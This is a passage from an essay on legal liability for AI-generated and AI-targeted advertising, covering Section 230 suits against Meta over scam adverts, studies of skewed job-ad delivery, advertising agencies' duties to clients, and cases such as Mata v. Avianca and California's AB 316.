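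A strict duty also gives advertisers a reason to check their adverts. Phlo stopped using the automated format for the adverts concerned and told the ASA that it had tightened its internal reviews. But when the usual penalty is an order to stop, the incentive is weaker than it seems. The agency in the earlier calculation uses software that writes 400 headlines a week for its clients. At 30 seconds each, one person could read them all in three hours and 20 minutes. At $30 an hour, the checks would cost $100 a week, or $5,200 a year.

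Suppose that without these checks there is a one-in-50 chance each year of a ruling against one of the clients, and that the checks would remove that risk. Financially, they are worth paying for only if a ruling would cost the agency and its client more than $260,000. If the ASA's own AI monitoring raised the chance to one in five, that threshold would fall to $26,000. Better detection could therefore partly substitute for a fine. American advertisers have another reason to be careful after a first offence, because the FTC's guide gives a maximum fine of $51,744 for each violation of an order.

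The main objection to holding the advertiser responsible is that it puts the burden on the party that can see the least of how the system works. That factual claim is well supported. The retailer, for instance, cannot inspect the text generator, and the ICO, in its response to a government consultation on online advertising, agreed that a lack of transparency and accountability was a key driver of harm.

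But the retailer can recognise a false headline about its own shirt without understanding the generator, provided it sees the headline in time. The complaint is therefore fairly weak for words and pictures, as long as the platform lets advertisers review them before they run. It is stronger for placement, which advertisers can restrict but usually cannot check one advert at a time. It is strongest for inferences about the people who see the adverts, because the platform may be the only company that knows what was inferred. The ICO's approach of looking at each company's actual role suits those cases better than making one company answer for everything.

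Holding the advertiser strictly responsible also does not rule out holding others responsible, and whether the platform should answer is a separate question. Golden Vape's case shows the problem with holding only the seller responsible. Golden Vape could not opt out, and nobody told it about the advert. eBay could have changed both for all its sellers at once, but the ASA's order did not require it to.

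## When the platform itself has to answer

In the United States, victims of a false advert can usually sue whoever placed it but not the platform that showed it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a swindler advertises a fake investment on Facebook, Meta is normally safe from claims over the advert's content. If the swindler is abroad and impossible to find, the victims have nobody to recover their money from.

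The protection covers only other people's content. Under the statute, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as its provider, so one advert can have several providers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, asks whether the platform contributed materially to what makes the content illegal. A platform would keep its protection if it only corrected the spelling in a fraudulent advert, but would probably lose it if it added the false promise. Text generators make it much more common for platforms to add their own words.

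### Writing an advert and spreading it

The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued Meta over adverts that used his likeness to promote bogus cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's tools, and not just the scammers, determined what the finished adverts looked like. In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Must Face Australian Billionaire Forrest's U.S. Lawsuit* (2024), Forrest called it the first US civil case in which a social media company had been unable to invoke Section 230 over its advertising business.

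On March 24, 2026, another judge in the same court, Richard Seeborg, decided two cases about pump-and-dump schemes. In such a scheme, fraudsters persuade people to buy an obscure share, then sell their own holdings at the inflated price. In both cases, adverts on Facebook and Instagram drew people into WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers recommended Chinese penny stocks.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days in January 2025, then fell to 15 cents when the market learned that the fraudsters' associates had been selling from a hidden holding of 240 million shares. The investors put their losses at more than $300 million. One advert appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, promoting a free trading group. The investors alleged that the fraudsters used Meta's tools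 to produce at least 86 variations of the adverts featuring her.

They named three tools. Flexible Format picks the images and layout that Meta expects to perform best for each user. Dynamic Creative mixes the advertiser's pictures, text and other components into new combinations. Advantage+ Creative generates text and images with AI. According to Seeborg's order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* reproduces at length, a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an advert offering 10% weekly returns. It produced several, including one that invited people tired of living from paycheck to paycheck to earn a steady income with "our proven system". The journalist had not supplied those words, so Seeborg attributed them to Meta. If the scammers had obtained their adverts in the same way, Meta had helped to create the fraud, and Section 230 would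 not protect Meta.

That "if" matters because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Nobody had yet proved that the scammers used the tool, or which words it had written for them.

The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* were financial professionals whose names and faces the scammers had used. They said that the scammers uploaded the adverts themselves, but that Meta became a developer of the content by amplifying it, using software to find the people most likely to respond. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026) rejects this argument. Judge Seeborg held that the scammers alone had chosen to impersonate the advisers, and that Meta's targeting tools were content-neutral. He relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions about much graver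 harms. In one case, a website had connected a user with a drug dealer before the user's death. In the other, a dating app had connected an underage boy with men who assaulted him. The Ninth Circuit held in both cases that features for connecting people were not content in themselves.

The two schemes were so alike that the scammers may well have used the same software. The cases differed mainly in what the plaintiffs alleged, since the advisers never claimed that Meta's tools had generated anything. The rulings are therefore poor evidence that Meta wrote the adverts in one scheme and only distributed them in the other.

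Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who wrote about *Bouck* for advertisers and platforms, think the distinction is hard to defend. They argue that a text generator should be considered as neutral as a targeting tool because it works the same way whether or not its user is honest. Their argument seems right about the tool's purpose but not its output. A targeting system shows a scammer's sentence to more people, while a text generator may add a false sentence the scammer had not thought of.

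### The retailer's headline under the same test

The clothing retailer's case against the platform looks stronger than *Bouck* in one respect. In *Bouck*, the scammers asked for a fraudulent advert and allegedly got a more persuasive one. The retailer, by contrast, supplied an accurate page, and the software added "100%", the only false part of the headline. That seems a very clear material contribution to the illegality.

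A platform that loses the protection of Section 230 is liable only if somebody proves a claim against it. Baran and colleagues point out that it matters whether a court treats the platform as the advert's creator or as someone who helped the advertiser. A helper is normally liable only if it knew about the wrong, but a creator may be liable without knowing, because intent is not an element of a false advertising claim under the Lanham Act, the federal statute that a rival shirt maker might use. The rival would have to show that the platform's tool generated the advert, that the advert said something false or misleading that mattered to buyers, and that the rival lost sales as a result. Baran and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the first of these would be enough.

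Tools that only rearrange an advertiser's material are harder to classify. Suppose the retailer uploads a photograph of a full-price coat and a line it wrote for its shirts, "Half price this week", and the software puts them together. The resulting ad is false even though neither part was false on its own, and the software chose the combination. Forrest's case suggests that this could be enough to defeat the protection, but Meta would argue that it only arranged what the retailer provided. The *Bouck* ruling doesn't settle the question because the investors had also alleged that the software generated new text.

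### Whether automated review is an excuse

The *Bouck* investors accused Meta of aiding and abetting fraud. Under California law, they had to show that Meta knew about this particular fraud, not just that it knew scams were common on its services. They argued that Meta had learned of it when the adverts passed through its review process.

Seeborg accepted that a routine review would not usually prove knowledge, but he thought these adverts were different because they were obviously ridiculous. The one with Subramanian offered possible daily returns of about three or four times the US stock market's average annual return. He wrote that if the investors could persuade a jury that such adverts had passed Meta's review, the jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent.

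Meta replied that its review relied heavily on automated systems, which might not catch every violation. Seeborg called this "confounding". He wrote that Meta had decided to screen adverts with software and "does not now get to claim it had no idea what was going on".

Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, criticises Judge Seeborg for passing over the question of when a machine can be said to know something. Seeborg may instead have regarded automated review as wilful blindness, meaning deliberate avoidance of the truth, but Goldman thinks that would also have needed a careful argument, given how much screening companies now leave to machines. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, adds that Meta lacked specific knowledge of these adverts, and that the ruling penalises it for having automated review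 instead of no review. Tushnet also notes that if the fraud was obvious at a glance, Meta can question whether it was reasonable for the investors to believe it.

These criticisms are persuasive on actual knowledge, because a filter that wrongly classes an advert as acceptable is quite unlike an employee who recognises a fraud and approves it anyway. But Seeborg's reasoning works much better when applied to negligence, which concerns what Meta should have noticed. The investors had also brought a negligence claim, which he allowed to proceed. Considering automated review under that claim would largely answer Tushnet's worry about incentives, since a platform that did not review its adverts at all would look more careless than one that used a filter.

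The distinction also applies to an agency that uses software to check generated headlines. The agency may be telling the truth when it says nobody there knew about the "100% recycled cotton" claim. It would still have to explain why it trusted the software to catch false claims about fabric, how it had tested the software, and why no person checked the headlines for products where exaggeration was likely.

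### What happened to the scam-advert cases

Less than three months later, on June 11, 2026, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act (SLUSA). In 1995, Congress had made federal class actions for securities fraud harder to bring, and investors had responded by suing under state law. SLUSA, passed in 1998, bars large state-law class actions that allege misrepresentation in connection with buying or selling shares traded on national exchanges.

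The investors had said that Meta helped to make false statements, and that those statements led them into the groups where they bought the shares. This argument had overcome Section 230, but it now defeated their own claims. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026), SLUSA barred the claims if the statements mattered to the purchase, and the claims failed anyway if they did not. The investors pointed out that the adverts never mentioned the company whose shares they bought, but Seeborg held that this made no difference.

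He left them free to sue again under federal securities law. Goldman doubts they will, because those claims are difficult to plead and holding Meta liable would be hard or impossible. An earlier commentary, Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*, treats that risk to platforms as more serious.

On July 17, Judge William Orrick dismissed two similar cases, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, and adopted Seeborg's reasoning about SLUSA. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* puts the investors' losses in those cases at nearly $30 million. The investors have appealed, according to *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (Mealey's, 2026).

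None of this would help a platform much in a dispute about shirts, because SLUSA applies only to securities. The June order also repeats the March reasoning about Section 230 without withdrawing it. But that reasoning is weak precedent. It comes from a trial court, so other judges need not follow it, and the Ninth Circuit has not reviewed it.

The *Suddeth* plaintiffs weakened their case when they changed it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* that they dropped their claims about the adverts and conceded that the impersonation had happened only inside encrypted WhatsApp groups. Meta called the concession "fatal". Price (2026) reports in *Meta Beats Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Again* that the court dismissed the case again on August 14, finding the plaintiffs' theory "not entirely clear", but allowed them one more attempt.

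Forrest's case has gone further than the others. The news site LatestLY reported in April 2026 that Forrest had asked for a ruling that Section 230 does not cover Meta's advertising business at all, arguing that Congress meant to protect users' posts, not a company's paid adverts. B360's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026) reports that on August 10, Judge Pitts found that Meta had destroyed essential data or allowed it to be erased. This finding concerns Meta's handling of evidence and does not establish that Meta is liable for the adverts. But it shows how much a plaintiff in such a case depends on the platform's records, since an outsider cannot usually tell which parts of an advert a person wrote and which parts software added.

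On the same day, the Ninth Circuit ruled in separate cases about social media's effects on children that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give a company immunity from being sued. Meta must therefore wait for a final judgment before it can appeal against a ruling that Section 230 does not apply (Hamit, 2026, *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*). A platform that loses on Section 230 early in an advertising case may have to hand over documents and answer questions under oath before any appeal. That could be very useful to a plaintiff who mainly wants an explanation, even if the case eventually fails.

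No court has found Meta liable in *Forrest*, *Bouck*, *Suddeth*, *Daigneau* or *Irving*. Victims have also tried to rely on Meta's terms of service, with little success so far. Seeborg held in both March cases that the terms impose duties on users but only describe Meta's aims. Another group of Facebook users was still pursuing such a claim in the Ninth Circuit in September. Meta argued there that it had never promised the "impossible task" of keeping every misleading advert from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

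### Audiences that no advertiser chose

A truthful advert can also cause harm if the software shows it to the wrong people. The *Bouck* investors alleged that Meta's tools had targeted them with adverts featuring people of their own race or national origin. Seeborg dismissed this claim because California's Unruh Act, a civil rights law, protects people a business excludes, and these investors had been included. He contrasted them with a woman in an earlier case who complained that she had not received certain adverts because of characteristics the law protects.

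Somebody who is not shown a job advert is in that woman's position but will probably never know it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who buy adverts and study who sees them. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues placed Facebook adverts for 11 kinds of job, aimed them all at the same audience, and compared who saw each one. Facebook reported viewers' sex but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records to build audiences in which Black and white voters lived in different regions, then estimated race from viewers' locations. They also swapped the regions to check that geography was not producing the result.

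The researchers did not ask for any audience to be skewed by race or gender. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female and the one for taxi jobs was 75% Black. Housing adverts with identical targeting also reached audiences with different racial makeups.

The researchers found two main causes. The first was price. Other advertisers compete harder for women's attention, so a campaign with a small budget tends to reach more men. The second was Facebook's prediction of who would find each advert relevant. To separate this prediction from users' own reactions, the researchers made some pictures almost completely transparent, so that software could detect them but people could not. The audiences still differed, which suggests that the software was predicting relevance from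 the pictures themselves.

These results describe Facebook in 2019, and Meta has changed its systems since. To account for differences in qualifications between men and women, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, compared adverts for pairs of jobs that needed similar qualifications. One pair was delivering for Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers were mostly women. Facebook's delivery of the adverts reflected the existing gender difference. They found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that automated advertising can avoid it. The same three researchers reported in 2024 that Meta showed adverts for some for-profit colleges to a larger share of Black users than comparable adverts for public universities.

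### A settlement in America and two findings in Europe

In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case on the same day. The government challenged both the targeting options Meta had offered advertisers and the delivery system, which Meta alone controlled. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed. It also agreed to drop a tool for finding audiences similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system that would make the people who saw a housing advert more like the people eligible to see it.

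This system measures the difference between the two groups while an advert runs and adjusts the bidding to reduce it. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference to 10% or less for at least 91.7% of the housing adverts covered when measured by sex, and for at least 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity.

A limit of ten percentage points is a real improvement but still allows a noticeable skew. Suppose half the people eligible to see an advert are men, and nobody sees it more than once. If 85% of the people who see it are women, as with the supermarket jobs, a man is less than a fifth as likely to see it as a woman. If 60% are women, the advert meets the target, but a man is still only two-thirds as likely to see it.

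The settlement was due to last until June 27, 2026. It resolved the government's claims without a trial, so it did not establish that Meta broke the law or settle whether Section 230 would have protected it. *Suddeth* was also about delivery, but it may not help Meta here, because Seeborg reasoned that the illegality came entirely from the scammers. An honest job advert contains nothing illegal, so any wrong lies in who gets to see it, and on that reasoning the platform would be the main contributor. Meta could reply that choosing an audience is part of publishing somebody else's advert, which the Ninth Circuit has protected in other cases.

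The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, raised a similar issue when it sued Meta in Washington, D.C., in February 2025. It alleged that Meta's system steered adverts for for-profit colleges towards Black users, in breach of local civil rights and consumer law. The claim concerns how the system distributed the adverts, so the Center does not need to prove that a college asked for them to be steered.

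In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish company had discriminated on the basis of sex in showing job adverts to Dutch Facebook users. France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. Both acted on complaints that drew on tests by the campaign group Global Witness. They treated the skew in who saw the adverts as indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it.

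Neither finding is legally binding in the way a court judgment is, so neither required Meta to pay anyone. They are closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, because a public body demanded a justification from Meta and judged the answer inadequate. Both findings addressed Meta rather than the employers whose adverts the testers had imitated.

### Should an employer who targeted everyone answer too?

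Suppose a supermarket advertises for cashiers, targets men and women equally, and gets an audience that is 85% female. It helped cause the skew by choosing the platform, the picture and the goal. If it asked for the cheapest clicks, for example, that could lead the software to show the advert mainly to whichever group clicked most. People who never saw the advert can fairly expect the supermarket to explain those choices, even if it didn't mean to exclude them.

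How much an employer is to blame depends on what it could have known. In 2019 any advertiser could see in Facebook's reports how an ad's audience split between men and women, so an employer that looked at those figures and ran the same campaign for another year would have a poor excuse. But Ali and colleagues needed voter records and an elaborate experiment to estimate the split by race, and an ordinary employer would not be negligent for failing to do the same.

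The supermarket also has little power to correct the problem on the platform. After a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook stopped US employers from targeting job adverts by sex, because some had used the option to exclude women. The rule is sensible, but it also prevents an honest employer from buying extra views among men to balance the audience. The supermarket can change the picture, choose a different goal or advertise the job elsewhere. Only Meta can adjust delivery person by person, and its system for housing adverts shows that it is able to. It therefore seems fair for Meta to carry most of the duty to prevent a skew. The employer remains responsible for noticing a skew that appears in its own reports and for not relying on a single channel.

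If the platform were held liable, the advertiser would still be liable too. The words "in whole or in part" in Section 230 allow an advert to have several creators, and the scammers in *Bouck* would have been just as guilty if Meta had lost. The British rule that advertisers answer for their adverts would still apply to the retailer if a court held Google liable for the headline. An extra defendant would give another company a reason to prevent the harm and give victims a better chance of finding one that can pay.

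Contracts can weaken that effect. Google's indemnity covers claims about targeting as well as text, so a platform with similar terms that lost a discrimination case could try to recover the money from the supermarket. A court might refuse to enforce the indemnity if the fault lay in the platform's own delivery system. If the court did enforce it, the supermarket would pay for the makeup of its ad's audience, which it had not chosen and, in a case about race, could not have seen.

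## What a professional still owes the client after delegating

Even if a court made the platform pay for the false headline, the retailer would have a separate complaint against its agency. The retailer had paid the agency to advise it and look after its account, and the agency left most of the work to the platform's software. The agency's remaining duties to the retailer depend on their contract, the law governing agents and the duty of care.

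### The duties of a legal agent

In law, an agent acts for someone else, called the principal. A US practice guide, *Chapter 3-13 Agency Actions—Agent Personally Liable for Breach of Duty*, lists four duties: care, loyalty, obedience, and full disclosure of material information. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of US law, loyalty requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit, and obedience requires the agent to follow lawful instructions. A loyal agent must also refuse any material benefit from a third party in connection with the work, unless the principal consents.

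Suppose the platform paid the agency a 2% rebate on everything its clients spent on automated campaigns. The retailer's budget would earn the agency $2,000 a month. Under the Restatement, the retailer's consent to the rebate would count only if the agency had dealt fairly and disclosed the material facts, and the consent covered a specific transaction or a predictable type of transaction. A contract clause saying the agency "may receive benefits from suppliers" would probably be too vague. The agency could then have broken its duty of loyalty by recommending the campaign, even if the campaign made the retailer a lot of money.

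An advertising agency is not always a legal agent, despite its name. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) points out that many people provide services without meeting the legal definition of an agent, and that businesses use the word "agency" more loosely than lawyers do. Some contracts settle the question. The advertising group Dentsu's terms appoint it as the client's agent, unless local law or custom is for it to act as a principal and buy the advertising on its own account.

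Advertisers and their agencies may disagree about what the agency owes when the contract doesn't specify it. *Media Transparency*, published by the US trade body the Association of National Advertisers, describes a study that the investigations firm K2 Intelligence carried out in 2015 and 2016. K2 found a "fundamental disconnect" in the industry over whether agencies had to act in advertisers' best interests even beyond what the contract required. Advertisers generally believed that they did.

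An agency that sells advice normally owes reasonable skill and care whether or not it is a legal agent, so the retailer's complaint about the target return does not depend on that status. A complaint about a hidden rebate might depend on it entirely.

DeMott and Tan explain that agency law generally treats an agent's relevant knowledge as the principal's when the principal deals with outsiders. If the agency knows that one generated headline in 200 is false, a customer suing the retailer may be able to argue that the retailer knew it too. But this rule does not apply between the agent and the principal, so the agency cannot defend itself against the retailer by claiming that its own knowledge counts as the retailer's.

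### Tools, subcontractors and services the client chose

An agency can delegate work to a tool, to another firm, or to a service that the client contracts with directly, and the agency's responsibility differs in each case.

Suppose the agency uses its own AI program as a tool to write the retailer's monthly reports. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, explain that under English law an organisation generally cannot be vicariously liable for a tool, because vicarious liability requires someone else to have committed a wrong, and software cannot legally commit one. The agency is liable for its own carelessness in choosing or using the program, and vicariously liable for an employee who uses it negligently.

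If the agency hires a freelancer to set the target return, the freelancer is a subcontractor. Under the Restatement, an agent is responsible to the principal for the conduct of a subagent it appoints. Dentsu's terms let it subcontract work without telling the client, but it remains liable for any breach by the subcontractor. The retailer would not need to find the freelancer or prove what the freelancer had agreed to do.

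It is less clear whether the platform is the agency's subcontractor. If the agency accepted Google's terms on the retailer's behalf, the retailer has its own contract with Google, and Google is probably not the agency's subcontractor. The agency would then answer for its own advice and settings, but not for every mistake in Google's software. If the agency bought the advertising on its own account and resold it as part of a finished campaign, the retailer could argue much more plausibly that Google was helping to do the agency's job.

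The retailer agreed to Performance Max because the agency recommended it, so saying "the client chose the platform" can also be misleading, even if it is formally true. The retailer's agreement may mean that Google is not the agency's subcontractor, but it does not excuse bad advice about whether to use Google.

### When the work can be delegated but the duty cannot

Some duties require more than choosing a competent contractor. *Woodland v Essex County Council*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2013, concerned a ten-year-old girl who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for an outside business, so the education authority was not vicariously liable for them. The court had to decide whether the authority itself owed the girl a duty to see that whoever taught her took care.

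In Woodland v Essex County Council (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority owed a non-delegable duty of care to a pupil injured during a swimming lesson run by a contractor. Lord Sumption explained that a defendant with such a duty can delegate the work, and usually does, but keeps the duty. The duty arises from an existing relationship and requires the defendant to protect particular people, so it goes beyond a general duty not to injure anyone. Relevant factors include whether the claimant is vulnerable and in the defendant's custody.

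*Woodland* is of little direct help to a clothing retailer, which isn't vulnerable in this sense and isn't in its agency's custody. But Lord Sumption compared the duty to an ordinary contract, in which a party that promises careful work normally promises that the work will be done carefully whoever does it. A retailer can therefore get by contract the protection that the schoolgirl got from the law of negligence, depending on how the agency's promise is worded. A promise to "manage your campaigns with reasonable care" covers far more than a promise to "introduce you to suitable advertising platforms".

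This is awkward to apply to software, because a program cannot take care. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe a related example from the July 2026 statement on AI and liability by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. In the example, a hospital trust uses a diagnostic tool bought from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, though it can ask the developer to contribute to the compensation. The example leaves some doubt about whether the trust would be liable if a mistake occurred even though both it and the developer had been careful, since *Woodland* concerned a duty to ensure care, not a guarantee of success.

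The Taskforce's statement is not binding, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges, who have decided few cases about AI so far.

### The retailer's campaign, from choice to report

Whether the agency met its duty of care depends on how courts measure competence. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that the *Bolam* test still applies to clinicians who use AI. Under that test, from a 1957 medical case, professionals are generally not negligent if a responsible body of their peers would have acted as they did, although courts can reject a common practice that has no logical basis. Advertising has no equivalent of a medical royal college, so the retailer's case would depend heavily on expert witnesses from other agencies.

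The agency exercised its judgement at four points. It chose the system, set the goal, monitored the campaign and reported the results.

Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports the Taskforce as saying that professionals should investigate an AI system before using it for a client, make sure it has been tested enough for the task, and be able to explain in broad terms how it works. Performance Max is a well-known product, so the agency would have little trouble defending that choice, but it would have more trouble defending the text generator. A competent agency could have generated 50 headlines from the retailer's own product pages and read them before launch. At the error rate of one in 200 used earlier, though, that test would have found no false headline about 78% of the time (0.995⁵⁰), so a clean result would have been some evidence of care but only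 weak evidence that the tool was safe.

The agency's most likely fault is in how it set the goal. Its target of 4 relied on the assumption that nearly all the reported sales would be incremental, and it did not tell the retailer about that assumption.

The agency could reply that many competent agencies set targets this way without testing for incremental sales. If that is true, *Bolam* gives it a real defence against the charge that it should have ordered a test. The defence is weaker against the charge that it should have mentioned the assumption, because doing so would have taken no real effort and the retailer could not judge the target without it. It is hard to see a good reason for any responsible agency not to disclose it.

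Legal Futures quotes the Taskforce as saying that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output is "likely to be found negligent". Overseeing the headline means reading the generated text, although people can only check so much. How to oversee the spending is less obvious, because the reported return was on target all month and someone who checked it every day would have seen nothing wrong. It would have been more useful to compare the month's orders with the retailer's own customer records. If most of the buyers were regular customers, that would have been a good reason to run a proper test of whether they would have bought anyway, though not proof that they would have.

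The agency passed on the platform's figure of $400,000. It should have explained that this was the platform's own estimate of the sales connected with its adverts, and that nobody had measured how many of those sales the adverts had caused. A professional must also disclose mistakes. Once the agency learned of the recycled-cotton headline, it had to tell the retailer promptly so that the retailer could correct the claim and contact customers.

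The agency may have had a financial reason not to test the campaign. If it charges 10% of the advertising budget, it earns $10,000 a month from the campaign and would lose that fee if a test persuaded the retailer to stop. Charging a percentage is not disloyal in itself when the client has agreed to it, but it makes the lack of a test look worse.

To recover the $40,000, the retailer would have to prove negligence and also show what it would have done with better advice. Suppose a competent agency would have started with a $20,000 trial that withheld the adverts from some people, and that the trial was large enough to show that only half the sales were incremental. The retailer would have lost $8,000 on the trial at that rate. If it would then have stopped, the agency's failure cost it the other $32,000. If it would have carried on anyway, perhaps to clear old stock, the failure may have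 cost it nothing.

### When the client insists

In another version of the story, the agency recommends the $20,000 trial and explains in writing that a return of 4 could still mean a loss. But the retailer's owner has heard about a competitor's success with Performance Max and insists on spending the full $100,000 at once.

The agency may follow this instruction. Under the Restatement, a legal agent who accepts the work has a duty to follow a lawful instruction. The agency would then owe the retailer little or nothing for the $40,000, because the retailer took a risk that somebody had explained to it. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe similar reasoning in the Taskforce's statement about clients who prefer to avoid AI. The professional's essential job is to explain the options, with the risks and benefits of each, and the client can then choose one the professional would not have chosen.

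Some professionals owe even less. Simon (2020), in *2019 U.S. 50 State Insurance Agent Standard of Care Update*, reports that most US jurisdictions treat insurance agents as "order takers", who must handle the client's order with reasonable care but usually have no duty to advise whether the cover is enough. An advertising agency that had sold itself as a strategic adviser would struggle to claim this standard. A freelancer hired only to enter the settings the retailer chose would have a much better claim.

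Financial advisers are a closer comparison for most agencies. According to the UBC Wiki, advisers must take reasonable steps to make clients aware of their options and the risks. They must also fit investments to the client's objectives and risk tolerance, but they do not insure the client against every poor outcome. An agency that followed this rule would ask how much the retailer could afford to lose before recommending a budget.

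Even when the retailer insists, the agency must still set up the campaign carefully, monitor it and report honestly. It may not publish a claim it knows is false, even if told to launch quickly. Its warnings must also be specific. An owner who reads "Past performance does not guarantee future results" at the bottom of a proposal would not learn that half the reported sales might have happened without the ads.

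### Lawyers, consultants, an airline and a software vendor

Lawyers have already had to answer for work they gave to AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and standing by them after the court questioned whether they existed. *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) reports that the UK Taskforce thinks a barrister who files invented authorities breaches their duty of care and may be in contempt of court.

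The American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. Foley & Lardner's *ABA says lawyers must understand AI* explains that it requires lawyers to have a "reasonable understanding" of the technology, or consult somebody who does, and to keep that understanding up to date. An account manager could reasonably meet the same standard by asking a colleague who knows the text generator well, and nobody expects the manager to understand the mathematics of the bidding system.

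A false citation is like the false headline in that a person can check either against a reliable source in a few minutes. Finding the error in the target return required an experiment, or at least asking a different question, because a more careful reading of the campaign report would not have revealed it. The lawyers' cases therefore strongly support blaming the agency for the headline, but give weaker support for blaming it for the $40,000.

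In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte Australia agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report had cited publications that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version kept the same recommendations and disclosed that the firm had used generative AI. A client can receive a refund like this without showing that it lost money by following the advice. But a refund would be a poor remedy for the retailer, because getting back a $10,000 fee would leave it with three-quarters of its loss.

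In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that they could claim a reduced fare after travelling. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline had published the chatbot on its own website, so the case is closer to the retailer's duty to its customers than to the agency's duty to the retailer. According to Legal Futures, the Taskforce found no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf of" a company.

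In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against applicants on grounds including race and age. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. Its ruling suggests that when a company delegates a decision to a vendor's software, people harmed by the decision may be able to sue the vendor as well as the company.

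Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley* as a case about responsibility for an automated agent's conduct, but the claim was about discrimination against applicants. The court did not decide whether a vendor owes its customers an agent's loyalty. A retailer would need a different argument to treat Google as its loyal agent, and Google expressly denies that relationship in its 2021 terms.

### Blaming the AI in California

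Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law mainly as a response to more serious dangers than those of advertising, such as chatbots that coaxed children into self-harm, but the law's wording is general enough to cover advertising software. Performance Max easily fits the state's definition of AI, which, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, includes any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

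Under AB 316, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise other defences and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The law therefore does not make anybody strictly liable. If the retailer sued in California over the headline, the agency could not use the defence that the software acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen such an error or that Google deserved most of the blame, and Google could still rely on its contract.

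The barred defence may be hard to distinguish from the permitted ones, because "the AI acted autonomously" and "we could not have foreseen what the AI would do" can describe the same facts. Blycha and colleagues, discussing the common law more generally, argue that a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, so a system's known unpredictability is part of the risk. By that reasoning, which also counts against Matthias's argument, the agency could not claim in a Californian court that an exaggeration was unforeseeable if it knew that the generator sometimes exaggerated.

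### Why Europe's product rules leave out lost advertising money

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. A retailer in France might therefore hope to recover its $40,000 from the maker of the advertising software.

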